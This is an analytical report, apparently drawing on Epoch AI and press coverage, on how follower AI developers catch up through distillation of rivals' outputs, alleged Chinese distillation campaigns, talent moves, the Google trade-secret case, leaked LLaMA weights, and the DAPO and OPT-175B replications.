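| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On AIME, the largest student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1, and the smallest just over a third as high. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, all the models except the smallest student scored close together. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would earn 25%, not much less than the smallest student's 33.8%.

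The largest student, Qwen 32B, has almost as many active parameters as R1, so it takes nearly as much compute per token to run. But it needs far less memory, because R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, while Qwen 32B has only the 32 billion it uses for every token.

DeepSeek says it trained the student models by ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 written examples, though Epoch AI's notes describe them as learning from R1's full probabilities. Because the models learned from text alone, the results are a better guide to what a follower could do with a rival's written answers. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total around 4 billion tokens. Training Qwen 32B on them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly a five-thousandth of R1's training compute, not counting the compute used to train Qwen and R1 in the first place.

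Epoch AI estimates that a model trained without distillation would need several times as much pre-training to match a distilled model's score on GPQA, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. These estimates differ too much to rely on either, so Epoch AI also looked for models that kept about 95% of a stronger model's performance across many kinds of task. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its recipe. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual knowledge.

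From these comparisons, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in compute several-fold. If "several" means three to five, a gap of about two- to threefold remains. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. The guess is rough because one comparison is of training data and the other is of parameters, and it isn't clear how either translates into compute. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

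### Anthropic's counts

Since early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of breaking their rules against training competing models on their outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its model Claude in China.

OpenAI made the first of the February accusations, in a memo to the House Select Committee on China. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the memo attributed DeepSeek's rapid advances to "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. A year earlier, after R1 came out, OpenAI had said it was reviewing evidence of improper distillation. Just Security took the February accusations to mean that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

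Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported a letter of 10 June that made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic published a broader report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for four developers and says the report also named Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

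| Published | Developer | Period of activity | Exchanges, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Weeks to months | 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | Weeks to months | 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Weeks to months | 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
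| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu | June to July | 3.4 million |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are consistent if traffic rose steeply. The June figure covers 45 days, an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. If traffic was even over that period, about 23 million of them fell in May and early June, which leaves 128 million for the remaining eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also mentions 3,500 accounts, compared with almost 25,000 in June. The smaller number may refer to accounts in use at the peak and the larger to every account in the campaign.

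Published totals differ for similar reasons. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives at least 44.8 million exchanges, which is the sum of the February and June figures without September's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, gives nearly 200 million in five campaigns for the September report alone. The four developers in the table account for about 190 million of these. The remaining 10 million or so is less than MiniMax's February figure, so the September total can't include that campaign. Adding February's 16 million and Alibaba's late-April exchanges to September's total gives roughly 220 million.

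However, the number of exchanges is not the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so those exchanges served customers as well as producing data. It also says Alibaba used Claude for engineering work on its training systems. SCSP stresses that the counts are a provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic says it identified the three developers in February with high confidence from technical records, and that other companies confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic also campaigns for chip export controls and used the disclosure to argue for them, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

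### Evidence from outside the companies

Chinese researchers' own publications partly confirm this. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a November 2026 Reuters investigation based on more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These papers show that the practice is common and not always secret, but the projects they describe are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

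A model's writing style can also reveal what it was trained on. Analysts look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often and check whether other models favor the same ones. Some of these comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give them, and says it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

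On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The accusation appears in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). For some of the six companies, it lists the American models they used and what they used them for.

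The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 models to train "R1 and V3" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 the following month. Of the 12 models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller GPT-4 variant existed in time to contribute to those versions. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August, after the period the agencies give.

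The agencies may have meant later versions too, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and continued to develop V3 after that. This would explain Claude 3.7's place on the list, but it would explain GPT-5's only if "mid-2025" is a loose description or a mistake. The agencies could also have merged records from different periods under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. Neither explanation has been confirmed, so the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

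Other entries also raise questions. One of the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Anthropic's September report, which covers cases up to August, mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and Infobae's summary describes Zhipu trying Fable and giving up. The agencies may have had information from other companies that serve Claude to customers.

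The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek would probably have paid little for the data itself. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, it would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to double that figure, about 140 times as much text as it used to train smaller models on R1's answers. The agencies' objection is much stronger if the true cost includes what OpenAI and others spent to build the models that generated the data.

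China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that companies all over the world, including American ones, use distillation (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. Reuters reports that in talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

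### How much Chinese developers depend on it

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' AI development. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

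CNAS gives the fullest argument that distillation matters. A student model that starts from a teacher's examples can solve more of the tasks in reinforcement learning, so it learns more from them. Its improved outputs can then go into the pre-training of the next model, so each round builds on the one before. When one Chinese developer releases the result as an open-weight model, the others can distill from it. CNAS adds that Chinese researchers have spoken of their industry's reliance on shortcuts, and that companies in such a competitive market would hardly put this much effort into something that didn't help them.

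Training on a rival model's answers is probably worth the money, but that doesn't make it the core of how MiniMax builds its models. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges came to between 130 billion and 325 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1 to 2% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. Even a modest improvement in its models would justify that expense.

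CNAS also overstates what the February figures imply for each company. It divides the total tokens among the three developers and says that each share exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the data used to fine-tune R1, which it puts at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times that amount. The actual shares were far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 4 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

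CNAS also argues that Chinese developers must be getting expert data and RL environments from American models, because China's own industry for them is underdeveloped. But they buy this material from American vendors too, for about $500 million a year if the estimate Forbes reported is right.

In February, Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial to how Chinese developers refine their models after pre-training. He thought MiniMax and Moonshot had collected enough exchanges to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 would have a negligible effect. September's figures weaken this part of his case. Anthropic now attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in just two weeks of July, and more than nine times the entire February total to Alibaba.

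His argument about reinforcement learning holds up better because it doesn't depend on the counts. A rival model can still help with this stage by writing tasks and grading attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude this way during a live training run, because it had spread its access so widely.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. He cited methods that Chinese developers had published, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's ways of reducing the compute and memory a model needs for long texts. American researchers recognise these as real advances, and a developer couldn't have learned them from Claude's answers, which don't show how Anthropic built the model.

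A developer that lost access to American models would also have other ways to train its own. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without any worked examples of reasoning. A developer can have its model generate many solutions to a task and train it on the correct ones, without a teacher model. American developers pay mathematicians, doctors and programmers to write out solutions, and Chinese developers could hire experts too. All of these take more compute, money or time than asking Claude. We would expect heavy use of distillation even if it were only the easiest of several options, so the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a developer would lose without it.

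Anthropic detected the campaigns but couldn't put a precise figure on how much the Chinese labs gained from them. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. No outsider has the data or the base model, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, perhaps because coding and science are easier to distill or because Chinese developers chose to focus on skills that customers pay for.

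Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a different conclusion from the accusations, saying that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". But a student model can overtake its teacher. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus even though, by his account, much of its ability came from distilling versions of Opus. Good data and quick iteration can put a student ahead, especially if the teacher's developer is slow to release its next model. Lambert considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier this way.

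## Leaks, theft and researchers who change employers

Besides distilling a product that the leader sells, a follower can learn from things that get out of a laboratory without the laboratory's consent. How much it gains depends on what gets out. An idea, such as which of several approaches worked, shortens the search, but the follower still has to write the code, prepare the data and train the model. Code and internal documents also save some of that engineering, but the follower has to adapt them to its own chips and pay for the training run. A follower that obtains a model's weights (its trained parameters) has a finished model and needs only chips and software to run it.

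### What a new employee knows

A follower can learn a leader's methods without stealing them. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers and moves between employers among the ways a follower can do this. In the earlier example of a search among 20 approaches, a follower that knows only that one works needs 10.5 tests on average. If it hires someone who remembers ten that failed, the average falls to 5.5. If the new employee knows which one worked, the follower needs only one test. Most hires probably fall between these cases, and some of what a researcher knows is of little use without their old team.

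Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but the richest developers also hire from smaller rivals and universities, and they can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for lower prices in China, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Hiring may therefore help leaders at least as much as followers.

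Chan, citing Carnegie Endowment research, told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. That figure doesn't show how many of them worked in China. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and guesses that pay is part of the reason.

Even if few researchers return, they could matter a good deal, because one person can pass an idea to a whole company. Some who have joined Chinese companies were senior. Baidu recruited Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, to oversee its AI work in 2017, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. These moves show that Chinese companies can gain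 knowledge by hiring, but not how much trial and error it saved them. A returning researcher's knowledge also goes out of date as the former employer's work advances.

### Suits between American developers

American developers have gone to court over departing employees, but the cases have revealed little about what their rivals learned. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees and encouraging them to take confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that she found xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

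xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and wanted to know what Li understood about it. Lin dismissed this version in June, without permission to amend it. She reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that doing so doesn't amount to asking for secrets. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it obtained no xAI trade secrets.

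The court never had to decide whether anything useful had passed between the companies. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the dismissal, points out that xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used the alleged secrets. That would be difficult, because nobody can read a training method off a finished model's parameters, and an accused rival can say it found the method independently. The lack of a judgment against OpenAI is therefore only weak evidence that researchers don't take ideas with them when they change employers.

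The number of lawsuits isn't a good measure of theft either. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for AI technology. Some disputes also have nothing to do with training models. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and OpenAI countersued in November, but the dispute is over plans for consumer devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI said in its filing that 400 Apple employees had joined it.

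### The Google files

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, gives a much fuller record of documents leaving a laboratory. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports prosecutors' account that he began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022, continued for almost a year, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google. A 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages.

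The files described the systems Google uses to train and run models, including its own AI chips (called TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A follower with these documents could have saved engineering time, but would still have needed the chips, the training data and a method for training a good model. The chip designs would have been hard to use without a factory able to make them, and the export controls also restrict access to such factories. The software was probably more useful, though a follower would have had to adapt it to different hardware.

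While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated for Zhisuan in November 2023, which mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The document also proposed adapting the platform to conditions in China.

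It is less clear whether Ding used the files. At the end of the trial, his lawyers argued that prosecutors hadn't shown he meant to use any of them, either for his start-up, Zhisuan, or for China's government. One lawyer said Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed about the start-up and found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. But the reported evidence doesn't show that Zhisuan reproduced Google's system.

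In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Judge Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) says he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) says he also noted that nothing at trial had tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, before he applied to a government-backed talent programme later in 2023.

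On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. That was above the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge said didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding has appealed his conviction, and the Justice Department has appealed the dismissal of the espionage counts.

The US State Department has gone further than the court. In October 2026, it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which Lu Qi now runs, and on three linked firms. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's finding that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets". The department didn't have to prove this to a jury. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, and China's Commerce Ministry says the country's progress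 in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets. The case is strong evidence that one employee can take a large body of confidential engineering work, but weak evidence that such thefts explain how Chinese developers keep up.

### Weights that got out

The best-known leak of model weights began with a limited release. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Training the largest version on 1.4 trillion tokens had taken about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Anyone with the file could skip that training run and start fine-tuning. The leak mattered less after July, when Meta released Llama 2, a better model that anyone could download legally.

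No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a current frontier model. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory accuses Chinese developers of collecting American models' outputs, which is different from stealing weights. The scale of that collection is a reason to doubt that those developers have the weights, because a company with a copy of Claude and enough chips to run it could generate as much text as it liked without opening thousands of fraudulent accounts. But a company might have the weights and too few chips to run the model, or a government might have the weights and not share them with companies.

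The lack of a public case is only modest reassurance, because a thief could run a stolen model in private and the victim might never find out. Companies may also keep quiet about a breach. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of employees' discussions about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the press reported the breach only in July 2024. A company that sold access to a stolen model would run a greater risk of exposure, because users can sometimes identify the model behind a product, as they did when they worked out that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi.

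### A stolen method or a stolen model

In the earlier worked example, the follower needs 1.5 units to copy a capability, 1 to repeat a quarter of the leader's search and 0.5 for its own training run. A complete description of the leader's method would save the 1 unit of search, and a copy of the leader's weights would save all 1.5.

The comparison changes if the follower also wants to train a larger successor. Suppose this model uses the same method and its training run costs 1 unit. A follower that knows the method pays only for the run. A follower that stole the weights has the first model but doesn't know how the leader trained it, so it also has to do the search that it skipped before:

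| | First model | Successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower without stolen material | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Stolen method | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stolen weights | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the weights revealed nothing about the method, they would be worth more at first, and the method would be worth more by the second model. But the weights do show the model's architecture, and they give access to its full probabilities, which are better for distillation than text alone. If this halved the remaining search, the two thefts would save the same amount over both models. A thief is also unlikely to get a complete method. Ding's files were about infrastructure, and a follower would still have needed to learn much else.

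Stolen weights also lose value as the cost of reaching the same capability falls. Suppose the theft saves the thief a $300 million training run. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer could train an equivalent model one year later for about $100 million. If it falls tenfold, the cost would be $30 million. A good method can stay useful for longer. The Allen Institute was still building on GRPO the year after DeepSeek published it.

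A stolen model still needs chips to run. A model with about a trillion parameters, like Kimi K2.5, takes up roughly 1,040 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need at least 11 of them, not counting the memory the model uses while running. Serving the public takes far more chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s for this at the end of 2025, and a thief competing for the same customers would need chips on a similar scale. An intelligence agency looking for software flaws might need only a few hundred copies. Three hundred would take about 3,300 H20s, a tiny fraction of the millions of AI chips in China.

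## What followers cannot copy from outside

Most followers don't have a rival's files or former staff, so they work from what the rival publishes and sells. Developers deliberately keep some information secret, such as the mix of sources in their training data, their RL environments, and the reasoning text behind their models' answers. Their engineers also learn skills they would struggle to write down, such as telling when a large training run is about to go wrong and judging which improvements to a small model will still work on a large one.

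If OpenAI published all its documents, its rivals would immediately get its hidden methods, but not its engineers' judgement. A leak, a new employee or a lucky guess can reveal a hidden method. Judgement is tacit knowledge, which takes practice or time working with people who already have it.

### What the R1 paper left out

DeepSeek described R1's reinforcement learning in enough detail for others to write their own version. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and two universities tried this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had brought to 47% on the 2024 AIME problems. They applied DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm as published and got only 30%, which is about five fewer of the exam's 30 problems.

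Yu and colleagues then made five changes, each on top of the ones before:

| Change | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30% | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% | 6 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% | 2 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41% | 3 |
| Give every token the same weight | 42% | 1 |
| Replace questions the model always or never solves | 50% | 8 |

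The first and third changes concern very long answers. The software stopped the model at a maximum length and penalised any answer it cut off, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring those answers made training more stable. Yu and colleagues later brought back a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows up to the 20,480-token limit.

The second change was meant to keep the model's answers varied. GRPO usually lets each round of training raise a token's probability by at most about 20%, so a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can become almost certain. The model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical, which left it little to learn from. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28%. Over ten rounds, a 1% token could then reach almost 12%, compared with about 6% before.

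The fourth change corrected an imbalance between short and long answers. GRPO gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learned too little from good long answers, and training did too little to discourage rambling ones.

The largest gain came from choosing questions better. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when its attempts all succeed or all fail. At 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right, so more of each batch is wasted as the model improves. Yu and colleagues discarded these questions and kept sampling until the batch was full.

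Yu and colleagues passed DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, but not necessarily with half the compute, because each step needed more sampling. They suspect that DeepSeek's paper omitted important details, and cite several other teams that had trouble reproducing its results. But their initial 17-point shortfall doesn't precisely measure the effect of what DeepSeek left out. They used their own set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and DeepSeek may have solved the same difficulties in other ways. The gain from each change might also differ if they had made the changes in another order, and a one-point gain could be due to chance.

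Leaving out details protects a leader only until one capable follower works them out and publishes them. Yu and colleagues published their fixes, code and data on 17 March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, so the next team could start from 50% instead of 30%.

Some of what the team learned is harder to pass on. Yu and colleagues warn that small changes in data or settings can grow into large differences over a training run, and that changes they expected to help often didn't. The reward during training was often a poor guide to accuracy on new problems. They also tracked the length of the model's answers and how varied its word choice was. Too little variety meant the model had stopped exploring, and too much often came with gibberish. A reader can learn from the paper what to watch, but knowing when to stop a run and what to change still takes experience.

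### Who reproduced GPT-3

OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier, who studied nine similar models for Rethink Priorities, found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. But the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, was published 23 months after OpenAI's paper. The only other group that clearly set out to replicate GPT-3, the research collective EleutherAI, had by then built a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

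Cottier was 85% confident that the only publicly known models of this kind in those two years came from companies that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or governments. He found none that a university, a very small company or a government laboratory had built alone. Expertise was the main obstacle after compute, and he estimated that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters, including debugging them.

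Even OPT-175B was an imperfect copy of GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) tested it on 16 language tasks without giving it worked examples. It roughly matched GPT-3 on ten, did worse on three, and gave erratic results on the others. When a reader questioned whether this was a successful replication, Cottier replied that he should probably flag the issue.

The work took less than the full 23 months. Meta began the training run in November 2021, more than 17 months after OpenAI's paper came out, so most of the delay came before the run started. Some of that time may have gone to preparation, but Meta may also have seen no reason to start sooner.

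Cottier's estimates of what the two projects cost seem to show a large saving:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about an eighth of what OpenAI did, largely because chips had improved. Cottier notes that the A100s Meta used can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's older V100s. The two models were the same size and trained on about 300 billion tokens each, so their final runs needed about the same number of operations. Dividing each project's total cost by the cost of its own final run removes most of the effect of cheaper chips. By this measure, OpenAI spent the equivalent of 4.1 final runs and Meta 3.5, only 14% less.

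In the cost formula, Meta's trial and error, including the cost of learning to use what OpenAI had published, came to about 80% of OpenAI's. That is far above the 18% and 38% implied by MiniMax's and Zhipu's accounts. But the cost estimates for both models are rough. Cottier's 90% interval is $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3 and $4 million to $10 million for OPT-175B, so Meta may have saved much more than 20% on trial and error, or nothing at all. Still, the estimates show that a large fall in the cost of replication can come from hardware rather than from copying.

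Cottier also estimated how far compute can make up for missing experience. On a compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI developers would have had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. On $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience could have done it, because they could afford more failed runs and less efficient training. He based this on a simple model that he was 70% confident was roughly right. Chinese developers are now in the opposite position, with experienced engineers but too few chips. According to Interconnects, their published research shows they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning.

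### Meta's logbook

Meta also published a record of what went wrong. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's notes, including the full logbook. According to *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the model, the logbook is 114 pages long and covers the work of the engineers who took turns keeping the training run going.

Hardware problems forced Zhang and colleagues to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months on 992 chips, and to take more than 100 machines out of service. They estimate that the software restarted the run at least 70 more times. At the speed they reported, the calculations would have taken about 34 days, but the run lasted 56 or 63 days, depending on the count. The chips were therefore doing useful work only 54 to 61% of the time.

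The model's error also sometimes shot up during training, even though the team had largely followed GPT-3's published settings. The engineers could often recover by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and making smaller adjustments to its parameters from there. They looked for a copy after which the numbers inside the network's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a different training algorithm, but it soon stopped making progress, so they switched back.

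They could not have learned from GPT-3's paper which of these measures would work on their own machines. But much of this knowledge has since gone into software. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 419 failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, and recovered from nearly all of them automatically. By August 2026, newcomers could take a course on the subject. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a large model how to handle failures and restart runs automatically. It describes its advice as practical and drawn from real runs on two of the laboratory's machines.

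It's harder to teach people how to judge small experiments. One of the main topics of a talk on OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale was the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger models. Zhang and colleagues, who trained OPT-175B, left out some text collections partly because they made training less stable in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't know whether the same text would have caused trouble at 175 billion without paying for another large run. At DeepSeek, reinforcement learning failed on small models but worked on large ones. A developer with more chips can test more of its guesses at full size, so its staff probably develop better judgement about the next one.

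### Nuclear weapons and fighter jets

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that written instructions aren't enough to design nuclear weapons, because the work also depends on knowledge that designers pass on in person. If design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them later would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it.

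MacKenzie and Spinardi base their argument on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. In The Independent, they described how the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

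However, an American experiment in the 1960s suggests that a small group can learn the principles of nuclear weapons from published work. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, and they produced a design. Nobody built it, so the experiment didn't test whether they could do the engineering needed for a working weapon, which had occupied so many people at Los Alamos.

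Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security, 2019) disputes the idea that latecomers can easily copy advanced weapons. They trace that idea to Gerschenkron and argue that it fitted the years around 1900 much better than today. Copying is cheap and fast only if the follower can easily acquire the skills and industry it needs, and if the leader's know-how spreads. They argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new part can interfere with many others. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

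Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Imperial Germany quickly caught up with Britain's Dreadnought battleship despite significant obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite advantages that included extensive cyber espionage. But The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that the technologies differ in more than complexity, because the Dreadnought combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth required cutting-edge research. It suggests comparing the battleship with precision-guided munitions, which also combine existing technologies and which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. If that is right, a follower can copy a technology more easily when it already has the components.

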